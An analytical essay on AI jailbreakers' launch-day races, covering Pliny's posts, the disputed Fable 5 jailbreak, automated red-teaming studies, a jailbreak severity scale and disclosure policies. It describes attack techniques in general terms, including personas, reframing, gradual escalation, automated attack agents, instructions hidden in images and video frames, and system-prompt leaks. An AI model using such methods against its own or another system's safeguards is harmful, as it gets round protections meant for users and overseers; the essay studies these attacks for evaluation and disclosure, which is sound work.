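| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | Autumn | Image generator | Unclear |
| Grok 4.7 | Autumn | Update from Musk's AI company | Unclear |
| MiMo v2.6 Flash and Pro | Same day as Grok 4.7 | Two models from Xiaomi | Unclear |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The next day | Large Anthropic model | No clear record |
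| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | About an hour after Opus 5.5 | OpenAI's other GPT-6 models | Unclear |
| Muse Ember | Autumn | Meta's smallest model | Unclear |

Going by the arithmetic, people would skip some of these releases. Willison puts Meta's Muse Ember in the same class as Claude Haiku and GPT Luna, which makes it a small, cheap model that few people were waiting for. Fable 5.1 updated a model that Pliny had already attacked in June, and a repeat jailbreak makes a weaker story.

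Six other models (Grok 4.7, two MiMo models, Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna) came out within two days, and even Willison wrote that it would take a while to assess them properly. At the invented rate of two hours per model, a jailbreaker would have needed about twelve hours to break all six, plus time to write up the results. Each post would also have competed with five other launches for the same readers. The crowded release schedule might explain why there is no post about Opus 5.5, if one really is missing.

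The lack of a recorded post from Pliny about GPT-6 Astra is much harder to explain. Latent Space's AI News reported that the launch had 36 million views and 164,000 likes after about nine hours, and called it OpenAI's most successful since Sora, the company's video generator. Pliny had posted about Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3 in July, though both probably drew smaller audiences. Unless he also posted about Astra and the record is incomplete, audience size alone can't explain which models he chooses.

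One possible reason is Astra's staged release, which gave some people access before others. In the invented example, a six-hour head start raises a jailbreaker's chance of being first from 67% to 98%, leaving 2% for everyone without one. It isn't known when Pliny got access.

Astra's guardrails may also have been too good. OpenAI says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer conversations and tasks, based on its own tests and on attempts by internal and external attackers. If stronger guardrails slow every jailbreaker by the same factor, m/(m + r) stays the same, but the race takes longer and the audience doesn't wait. If everyone in the example were a hundred times slower, there would be a five in six chance that nobody broke the model on the first day.

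Guardrails can also slow some jailbreakers more than others. A developer can train a new model on the published prompts that beat its last one, which puts jailbreakers whose best methods are well known at a disadvantage. The researcher who reported breaking Astra within a day combined five methods, which sounds more like an attack built for that model than an old template. That would fit the idea that Pliny's usual approach was no longer the fastest, but nobody has shown that he tried it on Astra and failed.

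### Why do bug hunters move on?

Software bug bounties offer a longer record of people choosing between new and old targets. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) collected the dated rewards from 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The site opened in December 2013, and companies launched a new public programme on it about every 57 days.

Most of the bugs were reported within weeks of a programme's launch. After that, the rate of discovery fell roughly in line with 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the launch. On that curve, a programme gets about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many per week after a year. The curve describes a typical programme, but some were quite different. Twitter's received reports at a nearly constant rate, and that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after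 it opened.

Maillart and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a single bug hunter. Each bug the hunter finds lowers the chance of finding another by a fixed percentage, because the hunter has already tried their best ideas on the software. The reward for the next bug tends to rise, but more slowly. With invented numbers, if the chance falls by 30% each time and the reward rises by 20%, the expected payoff falls by 16% with every bug. Eventually the hunter can expect to earn more by switching to a new bug bounty programme. Someone with different ideas may still find many bugs in the old software, so the hunter's departure doesn't mean it is safe.

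Bug hunters moved to new programmes much as jailbreakers move from release to release. They left older programmes even though bugs found later paid more on average, so the new ones evidently attracted them because their bugs were easier to find. Jailbreakers may likewise go after new models because they are easy to break, whether or not anyone is watching.

The comparison is also weaker for jailbreaks than for bugs. A company pays for a bug once and then fixes it, but a jailbreak template can work on one model after another. A jailbreaker who runs out of new ideas can therefore still do well at the next launch. Bug hunters also had about two months between new programmes, while six AI models came out in two days in autumn 2026.

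Maillart and colleagues write that finding a rare or critical bug that everyone else missed is a strong signal of a hunter's skill and can make a career, though pursuing such bugs is risky. A new kind of jailbreak could do the same for its inventor, which is an incentive not to reuse old ones. In the invented example with no reward for second place, a new method would need about twelve times the audience of a reused one to justify ten hours of preparation. With 80% of the audience going to whoever comes second, it would need only about 15% more than a reused one.

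### Which methods can keep up?

Reused templates suit a race because they need no preparation and anyone can paste them in. Latent Space calls Pliny's universal jailbreaks "skeleton keys" and says they built his reputation. He used the same basic approach from GPT-4o to gpt-oss.

Personas like DAN are almost as quick, and so is reframing, which disguises the forbidden request as something else, such as a scene in a game or a routine work task. Both take some writing, but a jailbreaker can adapt an old idea in minutes.

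Pliny's routine for a new model, as he described it to VentureBeat in 2024, mostly consists of finding out which techniques will work. He checks whether it is open to role-play, how it writes poems and songs, whether it can translate or decode text, and what its system prompt might contain. Someone with a stock of methods can use the answers to choose one. That should be much faster than starting from nothing, and it gives an experienced jailbreaker a higher m than a newcomer with the same prompts.

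His list of easy and hard targets fits this too. He named Gemini Pro, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o as the easiest. The hardest were models that restricted the input, for example to voice only, and the products that wiped the conversation, such as Copilot and DeepSeek. A jailbreaker can't paste a page of symbols into a voice-only model, and has to start over whenever a product wipes the conversation. Both measures most hinder people who depend on templates and quick retries, and might hinder someone with a slower, subtler method much less.

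The list is also evidence about which models jailbreakers target. GPT-4o was both easy and famous, so his attack on it fits every theory of how they choose. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, was also easy, but the jailbreak he called a favourite was of Claude Opus, the large one.

Gradual escalation starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. It is less suited to a race than a single message, because the attacker has to read each reply before writing the next message, and what worked in one conversation may fail in another. It is also harder to show in a screenshot. Pliny tries a single message first and adds steps if it fails, as someone in a hurry would.

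Leaking a system prompt can give a jailbreaker something else to post about the same launch. After the release of Fable 5, Pliny claimed to have got past its safeguards and later published what he said was its system prompt, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Anthropic disputed the jailbreak and didn't confirm that the prompt was authentic.

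The Fable 5 attack used several AI agents, and Pliny had publicly described splitting a job between agents well over a year earlier. If he built on that work, he had done the slow part long before Anthropic released the model, and the attack would fit the idea that races favour old methods.

Automated agents take the longest to set up but the least time to use. A jailbreaker can write a program that proposes an attack, reads the reply and revises the attack, then run it on a new model as soon as it is released. If only one person has such a program, their m goes up and they win more races. If everyone has one, m and r rise together and the chance of winning doesn't change, but anyone who still prepares a new method by hand does much worse. In the invented example, doubling both rates leaves the reused method's chance of winning at 67%, but cuts the chance for the method with ten hours of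 preparation from about 5% to under half a percent.

Some of Pliny's work seems to be new rather than reused. He told VentureBeat that he enjoys finding new jailbreaks and gave two examples, one that hid instructions in an image and its file name and another that hid text in a single frame of a video. Both depended on ChatGPT accepting new kinds of input. A release that adds a feature can therefore favour new techniques, because old templates can't exploit the feature and nobody else has a head start.

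### How complicated are real jailbreaks?

If speed favours simple methods, most jailbreaks should be fairly simple. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) examined 2.2 million real chatbot conversations for signs of complexity. Nearly two million came from two large public collections. The rest included about 78,000 from red-teaming events at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference, and about 91,000 from a website where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations.

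The researchers used software to sort the conversations by toxicity. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the chatbot's messages scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's did. This produced 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, and everything else counted as normal. They then took a balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and measured the users' messages in twelve ways, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, how predictable the text was to a language model, and how compressible it was.

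They compared the groups with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1. It takes one message at random from each group and asks how much more often the first scores higher than the second. Zero means no difference, and the researchers treated anything smaller than 0.15 as negligible. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three were above the threshold, and all three compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations:

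- Messages in jailbreaks were longer (0.20), so a random one would be the longer of the pair about 60% of the time.
- Their vocabulary was less varied (−0.18), which may be a side effect of length, since longer texts repeat more words.
- They scored lower on the compression measure (−0.16), meaning that the text was slightly more repetitive.

Users' messages also did not become more complex over time in the only collection that covered a long enough period. Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreakers are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that the usual story of an escalating arms race is wrong.

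The data can't support a conclusion that broad, mainly because of how the study defines a jailbreak. A user who swears at a chatbot and gets a rude reply can count as a successful jailbreaker, while someone who politely asks for bomb-making instructions as part of a fantasy story and gets a calm, accurate answer may not. Many of the methods in this section work because they don't sound toxic.

The complexity of a text is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find, since a short sentence can take a month's work and a page of odd symbols can be padding. A few famous jailbreakers would not noticeably change an average over tens of thousands of conversations. The study is decent evidence that people who provoke chatbots into toxic replies mostly do it in ordinary language, but it provides very little evidence about what wins a race.

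### What does an attacker set out to find?

A race also works as an unwritten instruction to break the model quickly and get something to show, with no set subject or definition of harm. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much written instructions change what an attacker finds. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some were just to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and defined each category of harm.

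The experiment used real instructions from five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them automatically against five open-weight models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Another AI model judged whether each attack had worked.

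| Instructions | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With worked examples | 21.7% |
| Without worked examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Risk named broadly | 18.3% |
| Risk named more narrowly | 16.1% |
| One specific harm named | 17.3% |

Worked examples were associated with about 50% more successes. If people respond in the same way, old prompts give a jailbreaker an advantage even when none of them still works, because they show what a successful attack looks like.

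Instructions that named the most specific harms worked better than vaguer ones for psychological harm, succeeding 22.7% of the time, but worse than vaguer ones for physical harm, at 12.5%. On the best-protected of the five models, attacks worked 13.9% of the time when the instructions said only "physical harm", and 5.3% when they asked for steps to make a particular poison.

A jailbreaker on launch day can avoid that poison, try lyrics, insults, medical advice and a dozen other things, and post whichever gets through first. This raises their m without improving their methods. A bounty hunter who has to get the model to answer ten set biology questions can't do this, so the two could have very different success rates on the same model on the same day. An early jailbreak may also show which subject had the weakest guardrails, while those on more dangerous subjects could still be intact.

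These results are limited because the attackers were AI systems, not people seeking fame. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail themselves, so the results for those two factors are experimental. But whether the instructions had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals they came from, so something else about those originals could explain the difference. The main patterns held when they repeated the work with a leading proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target. A different choice of target model changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.31, and a different kind of harm by about 1.24, so the kind of harm can matter nearly as much as the target, at least among these five models.

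### Would they do the same without a race?

Jailbreakers might attack new models early because they find them more interesting, rather than because they want to be first. Pliny liked his Claude Opus jailbreak partly because the model was creative and "genuinely hilarious", and GPT-4o could take in images and sound in ways that its predecessors couldn't. Most of the 28 people in the 2022–23 interview study attacked models for fun, and new models are usually more fun than old ones. This could explain much of the interest in famous releases, since the most famous models also tend to be the most capable.

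A new model has also had less public exposure, so its developer has had less time to find and patch its weaknesses. This is the closest parallel to the bug hunters, and it probably explains some of the rush. But it doesn't explain the reuse of old templates very well, because the developer has had months or years to train the new model against them, and it should resist them better than the previous model did. Jailbreakers who mainly wanted easy targets for their old prompts would do better with older models, or with models from small developers who had never heard of those prompts.

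Habit is the main alternative explanation for the choice of methods. Someone who has spent years on a handful of techniques will be good at them and will use them everywhere. Pliny also began with an old template in Anthropic's 2025 challenge, where nobody was waiting for a new model. This is only one case, and the challenge had its own time pressure and prize money, but it suggests that he would reuse his methods on launch day even if speed didn't matter.

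The record is also skewed because reporters write about jailbreaks of famous models, while a post about an obscure one can disappear within a day. Pliny may have broken dozens of small models that nobody wrote about, which would make his choices look more like a race for attention than they were.

Same-day releases could separate some of these explanations. Opus 5.5 and the two smaller GPT-6 models appeared about an hour apart, so the public had had equally little time to attack any of them. If jailbreakers went for the model with the largest audience, even when another was easier or more interesting, that would be good evidence that attention drives the choice. For methods, it would be useful to compare launch days with quiet months. A jailbreaker who tries new techniques on old models and brings only proven ones to a launch is probably responding to the race, while one who uses the same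 few templates all year probably just likes them.

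## What do launch-day posts show, and what do they leave out?

A launch-day post can be decent evidence that someone got a new model to produce something its maker didn't want. It is much weaker evidence of how often the method works or how much harm it could do. This is partly because of the format of the posts. Pliny's announcements follow a template nearly as fixed as the ones he uses for his jailbreak prompts.

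### The standard post

| Part | What it does for someone scrolling |
|---|---|
| Alert line | Marks the post as breaking news before the reader knows the subject |
| The maker, "PWNED" | Announces a loser, usually a company everyone has heard of ("pwned" is gamers' slang for beaten) |
| The model, "LIBERATED" | Includes the name people are searching for that day, and makes the attack sound like a rescue |
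| Comment on the model | Suggests the author has spent time with it, and may interest readers who don't care about jailbreaks |
| List of shocking topics | Conveys the danger to people who won't open the screenshots |
| Screenshots | Make the claim look proven |
| Sign-off | Gives regular followers a signature they recognise |

Launch-day posts put the verdict in the first few words and the evidence near the end, which some readers may not reach. Newspapers write this way too, and it isn't dishonest. A fixed format also saves time on launch day, because the author only has to fill in the names, the comment and the topics.

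The labels "PWNED" and "LIBERATED" don't show how fully a model was jailbroken. A model that refused nine of the ten topics someone tried could get the same labels as one that answered all ten. The list of topics in a post doesn't help much, because an author will naturally include the ones that worked.

### What is usually missing

- **Failed attempts.** Without them, readers can't tell a model with hardly any guardrails from one that slipped once.
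- **The number of tries.** A method that works on the second try is much more useful to an attacker than one that works on the two-hundredth.
- **The settings.** The same model can behave differently in an app and through a developer's account, or from one week to the next. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifier after launch so that it would block far fewer harmless requests, as the company explained in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. A screenshot from launch day records only that day's settings.
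- **Which model answered.** Some products pass risky requests to a different model.
- **Whether the output is correct.** A confident recipe can be wrong, and few readers could tell.
- **Whether it was already easy to find.** A frightening paragraph may match one in a public textbook.

A post could include most of this in a couple of extra lines. Leaving it out mattered a good deal in June 2026, when Pliny and Anthropic disagreed about whether he had jailbroken Fable 5.

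### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. When Fable 5's classifiers blocked a request about biology or cybersecurity, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would usually answer instead, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Someone could therefore type a dangerous question into Fable 5 and get a reply from Opus.

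Pliny announced on 10 June that he had "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used several AI agents together to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. He published screenshots as evidence.

Some onlookers reasonably suspected that the weaker model had written the answers. Fable 5 displayed a notification when it switched models for these subjects, so an uncropped conversation might have shown which model wrote them. Using several agents made this harder to check, since different agents can run on different models.

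Fable 5 also had one restriction that users couldn't see. For some requests about developing advanced language models, it still replied, but Anthropic had deliberately made it less effective. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the company later apologised and made the restriction visible. The restriction probably doesn't explain anything in Pliny's screenshots, because it concerned AI research, but it does show that users couldn't always tell from a reply whether the model had been restricted.

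Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny's post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It made four points:

1. Some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 at all.
2. The rest contained only general information that was already public.
3. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a well-known weakness of nearly all language models, but this doesn't switch off the separate classifiers.
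4. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material.

The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Most people in the field would use the word whenever someone gets a model to answer a request its maker trained it to refuse, even if the answer is harmless. Anthropic used it only for attacks that get past its core safeguards and give real help with something like a bioweapon. By the usual definition, Pliny may well have jailbroken Fable 5. But "liberated" suggests that he removed all the restrictions, and his screenshots couldn't prove that.

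Anthropic's first two points are factual claims that are harder for outsiders to judge. The company has usage records that nobody else has, but it was also defending a product it had launched a day earlier. It is unclear which outputs came from another model, and neither side seems to have published complete conversations that an independent tester could check.

Meanwhile, people repeated the claim without mentioning that it was disputed. Schneier's short post, for example, presented a bypass as fact. He may not have meant Pliny's, because researchers at Amazon had found a separate bypass, which led to the export controls of 12 June.

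Anthropic checked the Amazon result by giving the same tasks to weaker models, and found that several could identify the same software flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The same comparison would have been useful for Pliny's outputs, but it's not clear that Anthropic ran it. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak and that those reported so far were "minor", meaning that they reached only requests that were probably harmless, which its classifiers block as a precaution.

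It is still unclear which model produced each answer, how many attempts Pliny needed, and whether any answer on cybersecurity went beyond what a weaker model would have given him.

### 7,826 requests instead of a few screenshots

Nicola Franco, who runs an AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested the same two models much more systematically. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first released in June 2026 and since revised, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open-weight model with its refusals removed carried out the attacks. In one method, it built a branching tree of prompts and developed the promising branches. In another, it made a single attempt to persuade the target model. In a third, the software wrapped the request in a fixed disguise, such as a code or a role-play.

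A fast automated scorer picked out apparent successes. Five AI judges from five companies then assessed each one, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

| Method | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of prompts | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) |
| One attempt at persuasion | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) |
| Fixed disguises | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) |

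The table leaves out a fourth method, in which the attacker kept rewriting one prompt, because Franco ran that method on only some of the requests.

Fixed disguises worked on Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or about once in 2,800. Those 17 successes would be enough for several launch-day posts, and readers couldn't tell from them how many attempts had failed.

Depending on the method, the judges also rejected between 40% and 85% of the apparent successes that the fast scorer had flagged for these two models. Some of the rejected replies would presumably have made good screenshots, since automated scorers tend to give high scores to answers that open helpfully but contain nothing dangerous. In a small manual check, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then supplied the harmful material anyway. A screenshot cropped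 to the opening can therefore make a failed jailbreak look successful or a successful one look like a failure.

Jailbreakers who judge their own screenshots can apply whatever standard they like, and even the five judges disagreed about what counts as harmful. GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5% of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled only 20% harmful. Fable 5's failure rate under the first two methods would have been 4.45% if one judge's vote had been enough to count a reply as harmful, and 0.82% if all five had been required to agree.

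Both sides of the dispute could find support in these results. Franco got 620 harmful replies from Fable 5, including some in every category, so its guardrails could be bypassed. But cybersecurity was among the categories where its guardrails worked best. The tree of prompts worked on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, compared with 11.4% for Opus 4.8. This makes it somewhat more plausible that Opus wrote at least some of the cybersecurity material in Pliny's post, but it is far from proof, because Pliny is a skilled human with his own methods.

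Fable 5's lead over Opus is also less impressive than it looks, because it replied to only 56% of the attempts in the first two methods, compared with 91% for Opus. Among attempts that got a reply, the tree of prompts succeeded about 10% of the time against both. A newer version, Fable 5.1, did worse than either, with 8.2% of attacks succeeding overall under the first two methods. Franco used a different model to attack it, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

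The study has other weaknesses. No human checked the judgements on a large scale, and the judges never saw replies that the fast scorer had missed. They also rated harm rather than whether the instructions would work.

### Are the answers any good?

Jailbroken answers are hard to check when testing them would be dangerous, as with a bomb recipe. To avoid this problem, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers.

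The "tax" is the share of its usual accuracy that a model loses when someone jailbreaks it:

tax = (usual accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / usual accuracy

The jailbreak tax counts only attempts that get an answer, so refusals don't affect it. The largest tax across eight kinds of jailbreak was a 92% loss of accuracy on mathematics. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of the school mathematics problems right, so a loss of that size would leave it with about 8%. Some other methods barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a chatbot answering forbidden questions.

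The researchers could infer very little about the quality of a jailbreak's answers from how often it got them. They reworded mathematics problems to sound criminal so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own guardrails would block them. Two jailbreak methods got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. In another example, a jailbroken model's response would look like a complete success in a screenshot because it included detailed working, but it gave 7 kilograms when the correct answer was 20.

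Jailbroken answers can still be good. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama lost no less performance than smaller ones when jailbroken, but Anthropic's May 2026 study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found an average loss of 33.1% for the small Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest setting. Answers from a jailbroken model as strong as Fable 5 could be close to normal quality, but readers can't tell from a launch-day post.

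### A scale for severity

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes, add up the scores and convert the total into a level:

- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
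- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the final level if the scores seem too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, they rate it CJS-0 without scoring the remaining axes.

The worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have produced a large capability gain and been severe. If the same jailbreak got a model to find Log4Shell today, it would score zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

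A typical launch-day post gives quite uneven evidence on the four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Evidence in a typical post |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Very little, without a comparison with other models and public sources |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks the same method works on | Some, from the list of topics, if one method produced them all |
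| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the method into an attack | Very little, without the number of tries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Good, since readers can see whether the author has published it |

So a post gives the least information about the axis that can end the scoring. Most of the shocking topics, such as explosives and drugs, don't count on this scale because they aren't cyberattacks. Leaked system prompts don't count either, and Anthropic says it doesn't try to prevent those leaks.

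The scale gives a method zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and full marks if it is public. That is sensible as a measure of risk, but it also lets a company record a lower score for a flaw when the finder keeps quiet. Anthropic has an interest in how people grade attacks on its products, which is a good reason to want outside assessors.

Pliny would score better under an earlier scheme from the bug bounty company 0DIN. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives weight to how many models and vendors a method affects. A template that he can reuse on different companies' models would do well on that measure, even if none of the answers helped an expert attacker.

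### Does racing make the work worse?

Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after whoever described it first encouraged "hasty and careless work". Hill and Stein, who measured what scientists lose by being scooped, also tested whether competing to be first has the same effect in structural biology.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) starts from a trade-off. A scientist who works longer on a project gets a better result but runs a greater risk that a rival publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists would be expected to rush those the most, leaving the most important work the least careful.

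Structural biology is a good place to look for this effect because the Protein Data Bank records how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what scientists knew before they started, such as how many papers already existed about it. Teams finished structures at the 90th percentile of potential more than two months faster than structures at the 10th, and the quality of the high-potential structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

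Hill and Stein found that the drop in quality on promising proteins was smaller than elsewhere in government-funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. Promising proteins may be harder to solve, but if that were the whole explanation, these groups' work should have suffered just as much. In a separate survey experiment, scientists who were led to expect more competition planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

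Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running entirely new experiments that cost about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

By analogy, the posts about the most famous models should be the most rushed. Jailbreakers would probably first skip the checks that take time and add nothing to a screenshot, such as repeating a prompt twenty times or trying it on last year's model. Fable 5 fits this pattern, but one case can't confirm it, and nobody seems to have scored launch-day posts for quality. Researchers could test this fairly with a comparison group like the economists', by comparing public jailbreakers' reports with those of government testers who don't need to post first.

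### The jailbreakers' reply

Jailbreakers can fairly say that a launch-day post is a warning and needn't read like a laboratory report. If a company implies that its model won't help with something, one genuine counterexample disproves this, however many attempts failed. An attacker also needs only one success. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

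They can also say that withholding details is sometimes the responsible choice. Posting the exact prompt and the full answer would make the claim easier to check, but it would also help others copy the method. The draft severity scale treats a secret method as less dangerous than a public one.

This is a good defence of leaving out the method and the dangerous parts of an answer, but a much weaker defence of the other omissions. A jailbreaker could report that it took 40 tries, that three topics never worked, and that the screenshots came from Fable 5 with no switch to Opus, without helping anyone build a weapon. But including those details would make the post look weaker than a rival's that mentioned no failures.

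## When do jailbreakers withhold a method?

Most jailbreakers who keep a method secret probably do so because a bounty requires it. But when Pliny announced a universal jailbreak in July 2026, he said he was withholding the method because he feared that publishing it would lead to more bans on models. Six weeks earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over someone else's jailbreak.

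### Three ways to reveal a jailbreak

| Route | Who learns the method, and when | Money | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | Everyone at once, including the developer and any criminals | Nothing directly | Full public credit |
| Report privately under a bounty's secrecy terms | The developer at once, and others only if it agrees | A bounty, if the developer accepts the report | A good name with the developer, but little public credit |
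| Announce it but withhold the method | Whoever the finder chooses to tell | Nothing directly | Credit from people who believe the claim |

Pliny usually posts immediately, even when a developer offers money for private reports. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 alongside a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in the models. Dataconomy noted that Pliny posted his jailbreak publicly instead of submitting it. He may not have given up much, since his method was old and OpenAI was asking for something new.

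Private reports can become public later. Mike Takahashi reported a jailbreak to the bounty company 0DIN in March 2025, and 0DIN published it under his name just over four months later. But 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 61 public reports and 601 that were still hidden. Paying customers can read reports hundreds of days before the public can.

### Anthropic's challenge of February 2025

In early 2025 Anthropic wanted to test new classifiers, which it had trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude could and couldn't discuss. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, according to the newsletter item *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier private round in which 183 active participants tried to get a prototype to answer ten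 forbidden questions.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and VentureBeat reported that contestants were supposed to beat every level with a single jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions.

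Anthropic's Jan Leike posted that someone had passed all eight levels after about 3,700 hours of collective effort (The Decoder, 2025). Four teams had done so by the end. One used a universal jailbreak, another used one that HackerOne called "borderline-universal", and the other two used different jailbreaks for different levels. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total, which is less than $15 for each hour people spent on the challenge. Most participants earned nothing.

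Only one team clearly met the challenge's goal, so Anthropic could fairly call this a decent result for the classifiers. It would be equally fair for a jailbreaker to reply that the system was supposed to stop universal jailbreaks and lasted about a week.

Pliny complained mainly about how Anthropic ran the challenge. One complaint was about the interface bug that had let him click through the later levels. According to the notes to Latent Space's podcast, he also complained of moving goalposts and of failures by the judge, presumably the system that decided whether an answer passed. The notes include no examples, so it is hard to tell whether these faults kept anyone from winning a prize or were merely annoying.

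He also wanted Anthropic to open-source the data, and he didn't take part in the bounty, which was $30,000 according to the podcast's notes. But the newsletter lists a maximum of $20,000 for a successful jailbreak. He may have been adding separate prizes together.

His demand for the data was reasonable in one respect, because outsiders could have used it to check the judging. But some of the conversations presumably contained real information about chemical weapons and prompts that had worked. Anthropic could have published the failed attempts and the judge's decisions without the dangerous answers, though an attacker would learn from even the failed attempts what the classifiers catch.

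### What do bounty hunters sign?

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes the secrecy terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's consent. Neither that rule nor OpenAI's secrecy agreement clearly lets participants warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

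Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Some jailbreakers evidently agree. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on Hacker News objected that people who signed would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work.

Anthropic has different rules for ordinary software flaws. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the company supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

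There is good reason to treat jailbreaks more cautiously than a flaw in a login page, because instructions for a nerve agent remain dangerous after the company fixes the jailbreak. That justifies keeping the answers secret, and perhaps the full prompts, but not the fact that a jailbreak once worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly this division, with exceptions that would let finders notify governments and other affected developers. Both look for jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from looser terms, but their compromise seems sensible.

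### Why can't jailbreakers just copy software security?

Security researchers spent years fighting with software companies over when to publish flaws. The compromise they reached, coordinated disclosure, usually works like this:

1. A researcher privately reports a flaw to the company, or to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has done this since 1988.
2. The researcher agrees to keep quiet for a limited time, often a few months.
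3. The company fixes the flaw. If other companies have it too, the coordinator brings them in.
4. The researcher publishes the finding and gets the credit.

The time limit gives the company a reason to hurry and stops it from burying the report. But it is meant for flaws that can be fixed, and jailbreaks often can't be. After a developer blocks one prompt, the same idea in different words can still work, as happened with ChatGPT in 2023. If there is no complete fix, the researcher eventually has to choose between publishing a method that still works and staying quiet indefinitely.

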